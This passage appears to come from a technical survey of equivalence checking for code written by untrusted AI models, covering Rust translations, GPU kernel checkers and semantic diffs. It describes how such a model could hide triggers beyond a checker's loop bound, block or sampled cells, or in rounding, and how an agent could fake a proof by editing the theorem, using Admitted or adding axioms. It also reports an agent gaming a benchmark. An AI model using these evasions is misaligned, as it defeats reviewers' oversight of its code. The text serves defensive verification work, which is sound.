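Heimdall's "verified" verdict depends on assuming that every call to a kernel helper function succeeds and that uninitialized memory contains zeros. These assumptions let a translation fix an unchecked error or an uninitialized buffer and still pass the check. But the check never examines the code that runs after a helper call fails, so a translation could do something malicious there and still pass. The reviewer can switch off either assumption, as Dasu and colleagues do when they look for bugs, but then has to read the differences that honest repairs cause. Dasu and colleagues treat the translating model as untrusted,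 but they exclude programs written specifically to defeat their tools.

### A difference in loop step 11

Most programs outside the kernel have loops with no fixed limit. A bounded check deals with them by covering only executions up to a chosen number of loop steps. Suppose the reference adds up a list of payments, and the candidate leaves one out:

```
candidate(payments):
    total = 0
    step = 0
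    for p in payments:
        step = step + 1
        if step != 11:
            total = total + p
    return total
```

With a bound of 10, the checker writes out the loop body ten times and considers only lists of up to ten payments. For a list of ten, both programs return p1 + p2 + … + p10, so the solver finds no difference. With a bound of 11, the reference's sum includes p11 and the candidate's does not. The solver then returns a list of eleven payments in which the last is not zero.

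Raising the bound makes the formula longer, and an author who can guess the bound can always place the trigger one step beyond it. The reviewer can guard against this by using the solver to check whether the loop can run an eleventh time on any input in scope. If it cannot, the bounded check counts as a full proof. Otherwise, "no difference within ten steps" counts as undecided under the strict rule.

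Even with a small bound, checking a program that uses complicated data can take a lot of computation. Dasu and colleagues say that the bounded check in VERT, an earlier system for translating C to Rust, does not scale to programs with complex data structures.

### Leaving unchanged helpers unopened

When a model edits a large program, most of the code usually stays the same, and a checker can save a lot of work by skipping the unchanged code. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) defines regression verification as checking a program against an older version of itself instead of against a specification. The simplest way to do this is to generate a small program that calls both versions on the same input and asserts that the results are equal. An ordinary program verifier can then check that assertion.

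RVT, a tool for regression verification, goes further and replaces matching helper functions with unknown ones. Suppose both versions below call `tax`, a helper with 400 lines of rules that the model did not touch:

```
old(x):
    return 2 * tax(x)

new(x):
    t = tax(x)
    return t + t
```

The checker replaces `tax` in both versions with the same unknown function T, assuming only that T gives equal results for equal inputs. Both versions call T on x, so the checker can write t for T(x) and use the solver to check whether 2t can differ from t + t. The two expressions are always equal, so the versions agree whatever `tax` computes, and the formula doesn't include any of the 400 lines.

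This shortcut can raise false alarms. If the new version called `tax(-x)` and `tax` gave the same result for x and −x, the two programs would agree. But the solver may choose a T with different values at x and −x, and so report a difference. The checker then has to analyze the helper's code.

It can also produce a false proof if the checker leaves out part of the helper's input. Suppose `tax` reads the tax rate from a global variable, and the new version changes that variable just before the call. The code of `tax` and its argument x are unchanged, but the result is different. The checker has to include every variable the helper reads among its inputs, and every variable it changes among its outputs.

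RVT can treat recursive functions in the same way. It assumes that the inner calls agree and checks that the outer calls do too, which covers runs that finish. This fails if one version handles two items per call and the other handles one, because their calls do not line up. The 2022 paper shows how to expand the calls until they line up, and reports that RVT can then prove the equivalence of pairs that no other regression verification tool could.

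If the model changed the helper itself, the checker can no longer treat it as the same unknown function in both versions. Charalambous and colleagues replace the old helper, but not the new one, with a contract. A language model proposes the contract, and a verifier checks that the old helper obeys it, rejecting wrong proposals. A contract that is too weak can cause a false alarm but not a false pass. On EqBench-C, a public set of program pairs, their tool gave no false proofs among the pairs it decided, and it exposed nine pairs that the benchmark wrongly labels equivalent.

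### GPU kernels and the rounding problem

The same ideas now apply to GPU kernels, which AI agents rewrite very often. A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor. These functions do most of the computing in AI models, so a faster one saves money. They suit equivalence checking unusually well because a few dozen operations account for nearly all the work, and a slower version that people trust is almost always available to compare against.

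Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Fast kernels divide the work among threads and add numbers in a different order, so a check that required identical bits would reject nearly all of them.

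Testers therefore accept any result within a small tolerance, but a tolerance can hide real mistakes. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) gives an example from a published library. The kernel has stored s = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε a tiny constant, and it later needs v again. It should compute 1/s² − ε, but it computes 1/s² + ε, which equals v + 2ε. If ε is 0.00001, the result is off by only 0.00002, which looks like rounding error.

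*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes Volta, a checker first released in November 2025 that avoids tolerances by treating every value as an exact real number. For each of the two programs, Volta executes all the threads symbolically and derives an exact expression for each cell of the output. It also looks for data races, in which the result depends on which thread reaches a piece of memory first. If there are none, the order in which Volta ran the threads doesn't affect the result. Driscoll and colleagues proved the key step of this argument in a proof assistant. Volta then decides whether the two programs' expressions for each cell are equal.

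One of their examples is softmax, which turns a list of scores x into probabilities:

y_i = e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

Fast kernels first subtract the largest score, M:

y_i = e^(x_i − M) / Σ_j e^(x_j − M)

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second fraction by e^M gives the first, so the two are equal over the real numbers. Volta proves this even for kernels that update M as they read the list. Z3 returned no answer for the three fast attention kernels that use this method.

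Volta is complete for a certain class of kernels, which means it can always decide whether two of them agree, given enough time. For a kernel to belong to this class, the number of threads, the sizes of the arrays, the memory addresses and the outcome of every branch must not depend on the data, and the results must be sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials of polynomials. Sorting falls outside the class because what a sorting kernel does next depends on the values it compares.

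These limits also help against an untrusted author. A kernel that branches on a secret value in its input is outside the class, so Volta rejects it without having to find the value.

In experiments, Volta proved 26 kernels equivalent to their references, three of which were sanity checks of a kernel against itself. It rejected three kernels from an NVIDIA tutorial because of data races. Every comparison took less than three minutes. Language models wrote four of the kernels: a convolution that ran 1.8 times as fast as the standard library version, and three matrix multiplications by Claude Code. Volta proved all four correct in under a minute each. These proofs are useful, but since none of the four kernels was wrong, they are little evidence of how well Volta catches bad AI-written code.

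Volta has a serious gap for anyone who doesn't trust the kernel's author. A GPU divides threads into blocks, each of which computes part of the output. Volta compares only block 0 of one kernel with block 0 of the other and assumes that the other blocks behave alike, so a kernel that returned wrong numbers only in block 5 would pass.

### Checking thousands of kernels

Racer, which Vu and Tan released in October 2026, executes every block and, like Volta, compares exact expressions. In one bug from vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, a kernel combined the wrong pair of inputs. For one output cell, the reference computes c·x₀ − s·x₁ and the faulty kernel computes c·x₀ − s·x₂. The difference is s·(x₁ − x₂), which equals 1 when s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so Racer can report those values as a counterexample.

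If algebra cannot show that a difference is zero, Racer tries specific numbers and then runs the solver Z3, which is good at finding boundary cases like day 30 in the late-charge example. A function called `hardshrink` should replace every value from −0.5 to 0.5 with zero, but one library's version left 0.5 unchanged. Random tests almost never try exactly 0.5.

Vu and Tan ran Racer on 2,408 kernels from 41 code collections. It proved 1,698 equivalent to their references in at least one setting and found nothing suspicious about them in any other. It rejected 499 without executing them, mostly because they used features it does not support, and ran out of time on 14. The other 197 needed review, which led to 82 distinct bugs. Of these, 76 were new, and others have so far confirmed 41 of the new ones. Racer exposed 76 of the 82 automatically, and people found the rest by reading cases it had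 left undecided.

Racer's checks are often quick, averaging six seconds each in a sample of 40 equivalent kernels. Racer saves time by proving equivalence for one output cell and reusing the proof for other cells whose expressions differ only in which inputs they use. For one kernel, 16 proofs covered 2,048 cells.

Vu and Tan estimate that a tester who could try every possible input value but used a tolerance would catch 47 of the 82 bugs. The rest depend on things such as leftover data in memory or outputs that nobody compares. One kernel wrote 4,096 numbers into an array with room for 64. The first 64 were correct, and the others overwrote memory beyond the array. NVIDIA's own checking tool caught 18 of the bugs and Volta caught 9, largely because Volta does not support many of the instructions involved. This comparison favors Racer because the list contains only bugs that the Racer study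 found, and it gives no estimate of how many Racer missed.

Each of Racer's proofs also covers only one set of array sizes and one way of dividing the work among threads. A kernel can read its array sizes, so an untrusted author could write one that misbehaves only at sizes the reviewer did not check. A reviewer who knows which sizes a model will use can check all of them.

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) reports the largest test on AI-written kernels. It covers 6,988 programs that had passed differential tests after AI agents replaced standard operations with their own GPU kernels. The paper's tool, Dirigo, picks one cell of the output, works backwards to the inputs that affect it, and uses a solver to check whether any values of those inputs make the new program differ from the original in that cell.

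Dirigo found bugs in 600 of the programs, or 8.6 percent. Of these, 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, such as by causing data races, and 226 computed the wrong result. In one case, a loop stopped a step early, so the kernel added up 32 numbers instead of 64. The next operation, GELU, turns strongly negative numbers into numbers close to zero. The random test inputs made both the full sum and the half sum strongly negative, so the outputs looked the same. In 400,000 simulated outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, and the tests allowed differences of up to 0.01. A solver can choose inputs that make the sums positive, which reveals the error. The bug was probably an accident, but an attacker could supply such inputs on purpose.

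Dirigo reported 97 percent of the bugs within two minutes. Checking every cell was much harder. In 3,341 programs, Dirigo found no difference in the cells it had time to examine, which could be as few as five. Longer runs proved 1,646 programs correct in every cell. Dirigo reached no verdict on 3,047 programs because they timed out or used something it does not support. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that the slowest complete check would take seven years.

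Sampling a few cells works for accidental bugs because most of them damage the whole output. In 213 of the 226 programs with wrong results, every sampled cell was wrong. An author who knew about the sampling would damage only one cell in a million. Dirigo makes this harder by prioritizing cells written by different branches of the code, so it would probably soon reach a cell altered by a simple condition such as "if this is block 5". Ruling out such damage still requires checking every cell.

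### Equal as real numbers, different on the chip

Volta, Racer and Dirigo all treat floating-point values as real numbers, so their proofs don't cover rounding or overflow. Volta proves the two softmax formulas equivalent, but they give different results when a score is 89. The first formula computes e^89, which exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number (about 3.4 × 10^38), so it divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number", while the second works normally. If a model replaced the second formula with the first, the change would pass the check, and anyone who could raise a score to 89 could break the program.

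An untrusted author could also build a trigger out of rounding. Suppose a kernel adds this term to its output:

d = ((x + 1) − x) − 1

Over the real numbers, d is always 0, so the checkers would discard it. In 32-bit arithmetic, d is 0 or very close to 0 for ordinary values of x, and any small error falls within a test's tolerance. But if x is 100,000,000, then x + 1 rounds to x and d becomes −1. The kernel has no suspicious branch and no secret number for a fuzzer to copy.

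A check that modeled rounding exactly would expose this term, but it would also reject most legitimate optimizations. It is more practical to also run both kernels on extreme values, including very large numbers, very small numbers and combinations that nearly cancel. These tests still need a tolerance, but they no longer have to catch mistakes in the formula, so their inputs can be chosen to test rounding.

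## Proving that two programs agree on every input

A proof by induction covers any number of loop steps, including runs longer than a bounded check examines. Inductive proofs that compare two programs usually use simulation.

To write a simulation proof, a person or an AI agent chooses a relation between the two programs' variables. The proof has to show that the relation holds when both programs start on the same input, that it holds again after both run each matching stretch of code, and that it makes the outputs equal when the programs finish. For a loop, the relation has to be an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start of every iteration.

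### Two loops in step

Suppose a late charge grows by `rate` cents a day: nothing on day 0, `rate` on day 1, twice `rate` on day 2 and so on. The reference adds up the charges for n days. A model rewrites it to avoid the multiplication, and counts the days down instead of up:

```
reference(n, rate):
    total = 0
    day = 0
    while day < n:
        total = total + day * rate
        day = day + 1
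    return total

candidate(n, rate):
    sum = 0
    charge = 0
    left = n
    while left > 0:
        sum = sum + charge
        charge = charge + rate
        left = left - 1
    return sum
```

The invariant consists of three equations:

sum = total
charge = day × rate
left = n − day

At the start, `left` is n and the other four variables are 0, so all three equations hold. Suppose they hold at the start of some step. Since `left` equals n − day, it is above 0 exactly when `day` is below n, so either both loops continue or both stop. If they continue, the reference adds day × rate and the candidate adds `charge`, which is the same number, so `sum` and `total` stay equal. Then `charge` becomes day × rate + rate, which is (day + 1) × rate, and `left` becomes n − (day + 1). The reference also raises `day` by 1, so all three equations hold again. When both loops stop, the results are equal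 by the first equation.

The same argument works for three days or three billion, as long as no number overflows. If the candidate skipped the addition whenever `left` was 11, the proof would fail at that step, because `total` would grow and `sum` would not. No other invariant could make the proof work, because the programs would return different results for some inputs, such as when n is 12 and `rate` is 1.

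A proof can fail even when the programs agree on every input. For example, it fails if the invariant contains only the first equation, because nothing then connects `charge` with day × rate. Finding an invariant takes some understanding of why the rewrite works, although checking a proposed one is routine algebra.

### Refactorings that a script can prove

Many changes leave a program's loops as they were, so proving equivalence doesn't require finding a loop invariant. One common change moves a block of code into its own function. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (Britton, Pak and Potanin, 2026) describes REM2.0, a tool that makes this change in Rust programs and can then prove, without any AI, that the code still behaves the same. It uses existing tools to translate both versions into functions in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly called Coq). These functions return new values instead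 of updating memory. REM2.0 then generates the theorem that both versions return the same result on every input, along with a standard proof that unfolds the definitions until the two sides match.

In one example, a loop adds 1 to entries of an array. A faulty refactoring moves the addition into a function that receives a copy of the array, updates the copy and discards it. The Rust compiler accepts this code, and a reader could easily miss the mistake. The equivalence proof fails because the caller's array never changes.

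REM2.0 proved that 19 of 20 refactorings preserved the program's behavior. Each proof usually took two to four seconds, though the first translation of a real project added 9 to 15 seconds. The one failure involved a loop that Rocq could not confirm would stop. Britton and colleagues then slightly changed the behavior of each of the other 19, and Rocq rejected all the altered versions. They had chosen the 20 examples to suit the translation tools, which do not support concurrency, nested loops or functions stored as values.

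Even with these limits, a reviewer could ask a model to split a large refactoring into small steps that a script can prove equivalent. Under full equivalence, if version 1 equals version 2 and version 2 equals version 3, then version 1 equals version 3. The weaker form of partial equivalence does not chain like this, which is why the author in the earlier example could get a fee exemption through in two steps.

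### Where models' proofs break down

When a rewrite changes the loops, somebody has to supply a loop invariant. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, tested whether language models can do this. They gave five models 200 pairs of short programs in two made-up languages. In one of the languages, a loop runs while its condition is false. The models first judged each pair in ordinary prose, then wrote a proof in which every claim and every connection between claims could be checked automatically.

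The models gave the right verdict in 90.6 percent of the prose answers, but the checker accepted only 56.4 percent of their first proofs. The verdicts are weak evidence of understanding, because all 200 pairs were equivalent and a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100 percent.

One pair of programs computes a row of an image of the Mandelbrot set. For each pixel, both programs repeat a calculation on two numbers, x and y, that start at 0. The original resets x and y after each pixel, and the optimized version resets them just before the next one. In its prose answer, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but wrongly argued that x and y match across the two programs whenever the outer loop starts a new step. In one run, x is 0 in the original at that point and still 5 in the optimized version.

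A correct invariant for this loop has three cases. Before the first pixel, x and y are 0 in both programs. Between pixels, they are 0 in the original and can have any value in the optimized version, which is about to reset them. After the last pixel, neither program resets them, and each has the same value in both programs. Opus first left the whole loop as an unproved claim, then found this invariant when it had to write a checkable proof.

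The models failed in different ways:

- Opus sent malformed output in 58 of its 200 first attempts, which accounts for most of its rejections. With feedback from the checker, its acceptance rate rose from 54.5 to 97.5 percent.
- OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna often wrote true claims that did not fit together. In 23 of the 161 replies in which a solver confirmed every claim that Luna had left unproved, a connection between claims was false, usually because one stretch of code did not guarantee what the next one needed.
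- The Chinese model GLM 5.3 more often relied on a false claim, in 32 of its 145 replies that left something unproved.

GPT-6.1 Sol, also from OpenAI, did best, with 94 percent of its first proofs accepted. Across all models, feedback raised acceptance to about 80 percent. Unproved claims about loops were false 11.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.3 percent for other claims. The models also judged individual claims from their own proofs and approved 27 of the 411 that the solver had refuted, so an untrusted model's approval of its own argument cannot replace a checker.

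Some of the accepted proofs are also mostly bounded checks, which are weaker than full proofs. A model could leave claims unproved, and the solver then checked them with loops unrolled only to a fixed bound. In the first proofs that the checker accepted from Luna and from Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, such claims covered about 94 percent of the program statements.

### Keeping the theorem out of the prover's hands

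In Rocq or Lean, a proof about a loop must cover every possible number of steps. If an agent proposes `charge = (day + 1) × rate` as part of the late-charge invariant, it gets an error immediately because `charge` starts at 0. It can then revise the invariant, or give up and leave the result undecided. A bad prover wastes the reviewer's time, but a sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false theorem, so even the model that wrote the candidate can write the proof.

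The agent must not control what the theorem states. An agent that can edit any file could replace "the candidate equals the reference" with "the candidate equals the candidate", which is trivially true. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what to check after an agent reports success in Rocq. The project must pass the Rocq checker, and the theorem statement must be unchanged. The proof must not contain commands such as `Admitted`, which makes Rocq accept a theorem without a proof and causes no error. The agent must not have added axioms either, since it could use one to declare the two programs equal. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) adds a check for theorems that the agent has silently deleted.

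In an equivalence proof, the definitions of both programs need the same protection as the theorem, because an agent could otherwise edit the reference program until it matches the other. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system for proofs about real-time schedules, runs the agent in a sandbox and rejects any change outside the proof, except imports from trusted libraries. Its users have to trust the Rocq kernel and compiler, the permitted proof commands, those libraries, and the auditing script with its one plugin, but not the tools the agent uses to search for a proof.

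The audit has to run where the agent cannot influence it. Philipp reports several faults in agent-written checkers, including one that could print the wrong verdict. In every case, the code had passed the checks of the agent that wrote it, and independent review or testing found the fault.

### How much agents can already prove

Agents now prove most of the theorems they are given in such settings. Zhou and colleagues' agent proved 91 of 100 theorems drawn at random from a public collection of Rocq projects, with one attempt at each. With an inexpensive model, an attempt cost between one and two cents on average. Most of these theorems were easy, and 89 have human proofs of at most 30 steps. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reports that a general coding agent proved every lemma it was given from several expert-written libraries, including some very hard lemmas.

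Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) applied this ability to equivalence in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*. An agent receives a function written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and must return a faster function with a proof that the two are equal. One function finds the most numbers that can be picked from a list, in order, so that each is larger than the last. The original tries both taking and skipping each number, so every extra number can double its work. The agent's version works backwards from the end of the list and, for each number, records in a table the length of the longest selection that starts with it. The steps of the two programs do not correspond, so the proof instead shows that each table entry equals the value the original would have computed after taking that number.

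Agents produced faster versions of 156 of 189 such functions, each proved to equal the original on every input. The agent that built the key-value store exploited the benchmark it was shown, and requiring a proof removes that danger. An agent can still use the benchmark to make the code faster on some inputs, but it can't make the code wrong on the others.

Ye and colleagues also had agents translate 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust to Lean and speed them up with 92 proved rewrites. The proofs compare the Lean code before and after each rewrite. Only tests compare the first Lean version with the original application, so a trigger that slipped in during translation would remain. The proofs also don't cover functions that read or write files or call code in other languages.

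### One list in two layouts

R2C2, the tool that checks Rust translations of C programs, works on the original C code instead of a Lean copy. It compiles both programs to LLVM IR with fixed settings, which turn off optimizations such as loop unrolling that might change the structure of only one program. An AI agent then pairs the C arguments with the Rust ones. For the function that looks for duplicates in a list, it pairs C's pointer and length with Rust's single argument and labels both as a list. Kim and colleagues provide similar shared abstractions for strings, records, tables and files.

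The pairing becomes part of the theorem, and the kernel cannot check whether it is right. Suppose a function moves money between two accounts, and the agent pairs the sender in C with the recipient in Rust. A translation that moved the money in the wrong direction would then pass. The pairing is short, so a reviewer who doesn't trust the agents should read it.

The simulation of the duplicate finder starts with the same list in both memories. The C program copies the numbers into a local array and the Rust program copies them into Rust's own kind of list, so the copies agree. Both programs then call a sorting function. The C function takes pointers to the first number and to the position just after the last, while the Rust function takes a pointer and a length. Both functions are specified to leave the same numbers in ascending order, so the copies still agree, and the proof doesn't depend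 on how either function sorts. Both programs then loop through the sorted numbers and compare neighbors. The loop invariant is that when C is at position i, Rust is at the pair that starts at position i − 1, so both compare the same two numbers. The loops stop together and the programs return the same answer.

An agent would have far more to prove if it had to start from nothing each time. Kim and colleagues split the proof into a chain, which works because a program that refines a second program also refines anything the second one refines. With ⊑ for "refines", the chain is:

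```
Rust program
  ⊑ Rust program with library calls expanded              (1)
  ⊑ annotated C program with library calls expanded       (2)
  ⊑ annotated C program                                   (3)
  ⊑ C program                                             (4)
```

The annotations record what each part of memory represents and do not affect what the program does. Kim and colleagues proved links 1, 3 and 4 once, for all programs. For each translation, an agent has to prove only link 2, the simulation. The agent may edit only its own proof files. When it finishes, the Rocq kernel checks the proof, and R2C2 confirms that the agent has not added axioms or skipped any steps.

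R2C2 also assumes that the translation uses only safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler rules out most memory errors. Compiled code can contain placeholders for undefined values, and R2C2 replaces them in a way that could hide a difference if the Rust program read one, which safe Rust never does. A reviewer of untrusted code should therefore set the compiler to reject `unsafe` blocks.

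### What happened to 519 translations

Kim and colleagues tested R2C2 on 519 C programs that GPT-6 Sol had translated into Rust. Most are small algorithm exercises, and the average length is 13 lines.

| Outcome | Translations | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 486 | |
| Wrong translation | 3 | One cuts off a string length differently; two handle a lack of memory differently |
| False alarm | 23 | 20 integer overflows and 3 accesses past the end of a table row, all undefined in C |
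| No verdict | 7 | Unsupported features, including four programs whose records refer to records of the same type |

The first wrong translation differs from the C program on a string of 2^32 + 3 characters, about four gigabytes. Both programs store the string's length in a 32-bit integer, which wraps around to 3. The C program processes three characters and stops, but the Rust program keeps going through the string and crashes when it runs past the end of a short array. In the other two wrong translations, if the computer has no memory left, the Rust program crashes, while the C program receives a null pointer. Kim and colleagues note that many people would accept this difference.

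All three are probably accidents, but like planted triggers, they show up only under rare conditions. VERT, the earlier tool that uses bounded checks, and RustAssure, which executes both programs symbolically, produced no valid counterexample for any of them. VERT also reported false counterexamples for 120 of the translations that R2C2 proved correct. In 65 of these, it had called a function with impossible inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. A reviewer would have to check all 120 to find out that the translations were correct.

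R2C2 took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 per translation on average, not counting the seven failures. Half of the translations took no more than 13 minutes and cost no more than $1.09, but one with three nested loops took 5.6 hours and cost $44. GPT-6.1 Terra has a lower price per token than GPT-6.1 Sol, but it cost more on the seven hardest programs in a smaller comparison, averaging $41 against Sol's $27. Terra also failed on one of the seven, while Sol proved them all.

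These figures are modest for code that protects money or private data, but the programs are tiny. Kim and colleagues also tested a more realistic program, the image compression library QOI, which has 312 lines of C. R2C2 took 12.6 hours to prove the translation of its reading function equivalent to the original, and 7.0 hours for its writing function.

Both functions work with files, so Kim and colleagues had to describe opening, reading and closing a file as events in the program's trace. The Rust program must produce the same events as the C program. A translation that opened an extra file would fail the check. A harmless translation would also fail if it read in one call what the C program reads in several, because the number of events would differ. Kim and colleagues do not claim full support for files, and network traffic would need similar work.

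### GPU kernels against a mathematical definition

To check a GPU kernel, Volta needs a second kernel to compare it with, and it examines only block 0. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) instead compares all blocks of a kernel with a short definition in PyTorch, a library in which programmers describe AI models as operations on whole arrays. The definition of matrix multiplication, for example, is a single operation, while one kernel that computes it has about 300 lines.

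Before looking at any kernel, people define in Lean what each GPU instruction does and test those definitions on real hardware. A fixed program, not an agent, then translates the kernel into Lean. The task determines the theorem, so no agent writes that either. An agent does write the Lean version of the PyTorch definition, without seeing any kernel. Zhang and colleagues test that version against PyTorch, but they have no proof that it is correct.

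LARK first proves that the kernel has no data races. In the matrix example, threads load a piece of each matrix into shared memory, multiply the pieces and load the next ones. If a programmer leaves out the instruction that makes threads wait for each other, a fast thread can overwrite a piece that a slow one is still reading. The kernel may still pass every test on a particular GPU because its threads happen to run in a safe order. But the Lean proof fails and identifies two threads that use the same memory cell.

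The translated kernel is still one long sequence of instructions, with no loops to do induction on. An agent regroups it into loops and blocks, and proves that the regrouped program does exactly what the original does. This proof fails if the regrouping is wrong. In the matrix kernel, twelve cases become one block that runs four times. Agents then prove that each part computes its share of the PyTorch result, using induction for the loops.

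Zhang and colleagues tested this on kernels that a language model had written. With GLM 5.3 writing the proofs, LARK verified 10 of 12 single-operation kernels in each of two GPU languages and 9 of 12 in a third. Of the five kernels that combine several operations, it verified one with GLM and all five with Opus 5.5. In every failure, the agent ran out of attempts or money without showing that the kernel was wrong. GLM used roughly 300 million input tokens for each kernel it proved.

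LARK was also tested on 42 faulty kernels, each made by changing one detail in a verified kernel, such as an operator, a loop bound or a waiting instruction. It rejected all 42. A sound checker has to reject a kernel that computes the wrong result, so this mainly tests whether the theorem and the GPU model are right. If the theorem had been too weak, LARK would have accepted some of them.

LARK verified nine of ten kernels adapted from published libraries. The tenth is a softmax kernel from llm.c, a small program for training language models. In its last pass, one thread reads a cell of the output while another thread may be writing to it. The kernel discards the value it reads, so the race is harmless and comparing outputs could not reveal it. LARK rejects both harmless and harmful races, so a person then has to decide which kind it is.

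Zhang and colleagues had to rewrite parts of these kernels first, and in nine of the ten this slightly changed the code's meaning. For example, they treated a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The theorems are about the rewritten kernels, so they would not cover a trigger in the original that needs an index too large for 32 bits.

Like the other GPU checkers, LARK uses exact arithmetic, so it proves nothing about rounding. Its model of the GPU has unlimited memory, and the theorem covers only the memory cells where the output belongs. A kernel that returned the right answer but overwrote another program's data would pass, so a reviewer who doesn't trust the author has to check separately that the kernel stays within its own memory.

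## Reviewing intended changes with a semantic diff

When someone asks a model for a bug fix or a new feature, the new program should behave differently from the old one, so a reviewer learns nothing new from the verdict "different". Lahiri (2015) points out in *Differential and cross-version program verification* that most software changes are of this kind. The reviewer needs to know which inputs make the two versions behave differently and what each version does on those inputs. A semantic diff reports this, whereas a textual diff lists the lines that changed.

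### The same change as text and as behavior

The JavaScript change below, adapted from Hanam, Mesbah and Holmes (2019), *Aiding Code Change Understanding with Semantic Change Impact Analysis*, renames a function and shortens a condition:

```
- function hypotenuse(a, b) {
-     if (a == null || b == null) return undefined;
+ function longestSide(a, b) {
+     if (!a || !b) return undefined;
      return Math.sqrt(a * a + b * b);
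  }
```

The textual diff gives both edits the same prominence, but only one of them affects results. In JavaScript, `a == null` is true only if `a` is missing, while `!a` is also true if `a` is 0. For ordinary numbers, the semantic diff has a single row:

| Inputs | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 or b = 0 | √(a² + b²) | undefined |

Sides of 0 and 5 used to give 5 and now give no result. The new name doesn't appear in the table, because it changes nothing as long as every caller uses it.

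Differential symbolic execution, the subject of a dissertation by Person (2009), produces tables of this kind by comparing the formulas that symbolic execution derives for the two versions. In the late-charge example, the solver returned only one counterexample, but this comparison gives the whole condition: on day 30, for any amount, the old version returns the amount and the new one adds 500. A NASA poster by Person has a similar table for a function called `match`. Version 3 crashes if either of its two inputs is missing. Version 4 returns true if both are missing and false if only one is. A reviewer can compare this change with the request in a few seconds.

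A condition can be useful even when nobody can find an input that satisfies it. If the code stores only a hash of the exempt account number, a solver probably cannot work out the number. But a tool that treats the hash as an unknown function can still report that the fee drops to 0 whenever the account's hash equals the stored constant, which is enough to make a reviewer question the change.

### Comparing one procedure at a time

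Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2012) built *SymDiff*, a semantic diff tool for larger programs. It works on Boogie, an intermediate language for verification, so it can compare programs in any language that has a translator to Boogie, including C, C# and x86 machine code. SymDiff can start with the procedures that call no others and work upwards. Like RVT, it treats each pair of procedures it has proved equal as the same unknown function when it checks their callers.

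The reviewer can then skip every procedure whose behavior SymDiff has proved unchanged, even if its text is different. In an example from Lahiri's slides, *Differential program verification*, a procedure is changed to compute `2 * x` instead of `x + x`. It passes the result to a second procedure, which calls a third. A tool that only follows dependencies would mark all three for review, but a proof that the passed value is the same removes the second and third from the list.

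When two procedures differ, the explanation may be hard to read. Lahiri says users have to understand how the tool models memory. For C programs, the tool treats a pointer as an integer and each field of a record as one large array, so a difference in a box's height, for example, may show up as a different number at some position in an array.

SymDiff can also check only whether some input is safe in the old version but unsafe in the new one. In Lahiri's example, a loop copies text until the text ends or the destination is full. The safe version checks for room before reading the next character. If a change swaps the two tests, the function reads the source even when there is no room, and SymDiff returns a counterexample with a destination size of 0 and an invalid source address. It can prove the reverse change safe without anyone describing the valid inputs. This check is good at catching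 new memory errors, but a change that adds an exemption for one account would pass because it violates no safety rule.

### How much of the input space changes

*Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis* (Sarker, Satter and Bultan, 2026) estimates the share of inputs on which two versions differ. The tool divides the range of an input in half and uses a solver to check whether the versions agree everywhere or disagree everywhere in each half. If neither is true, it divides that half again.

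One of their examples is a security patch to FFmpeg, a video program. The old code rejected a count that was too large, and the patch adds "or count <= 0" to the condition. This changes the result only for a count of 0, although from the text the patch seems to reject about half of all 32-bit integers for the first time. The old code already rejected negative counts because C converts them to very large positive numbers for this comparison. By contrast, a Linux patch that adds a limit of 536,870,911 to another count changes the result for 87.5 percent of inputs.

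The share of inputs for which a patch changes the result helps expose clumsy fixes. Sarker and colleagues compared good and bad patches for 50 programs. The bad patches, most of them written by GPT-4o, removed the flaw by hard-coding a value or rejecting far too many inputs. Good patches changed the result for 29 percent of inputs on average, and bad ones for 97 percent. The programs in their experiments have between 8 and 64 lines.

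Sarker and colleagues suggest that maintainers pay more attention to patches that affect a large share of inputs. For untrusted code, this ranking would put the most dangerous changes last. The exempt account is one of 2^64 possible values, so its share is practically zero. The search can also fail to resolve such a small difference. For a single 32-bit input, it stops halving the range after eight rounds, when each piece still contains about 16.8 million values. The tool does not wrongly call such a piece equal, but somebody has to search it for the value that differs. A reviewer should read the conditions themselves. Some narrow conditions are natural, such as a check for an empty list, so the reviewer should be most suspicious of those with no obvious purpose, such as a check for one 19-digit account number.

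### A caller that reads only the width

Sometimes the reviewer accepts that a function has changed and wants to know whether the code that calls it still works. The `shrink` example from Charalambous and colleagues, in which a fix corrects a box's height, is such a case. For a box 10 wide and 6 high, the old version gives 8 by 6 and the new one 8 by 4. A semantic diff of `shrink` would therefore report a change for practically every box. The caller `usable_width` reads only the width, and a contract for the old `shrink` can show that the fix does not affect it:

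```
shrink(box, out)
    requires:    box and out are valid
    may modify:  out.width, out.height
    guarantees:  out.width = box.width - 2
```

ESBMC, a verifier for C programs, makes two checks. It first confirms that the old `shrink` satisfies the contract on every valid input. It then replaces the old `shrink` with the contract, runs the new code symbolically, and searches for a box on which the widths differ. For the 10-by-6 box, the contract fixes the width at 8 but allows any height, even 900. The new width is also 8. The widths match for every other box too, so the check passes. If the new version returned a different width for boxes exactly 4,096 wide, the second check would fail and return such a box.

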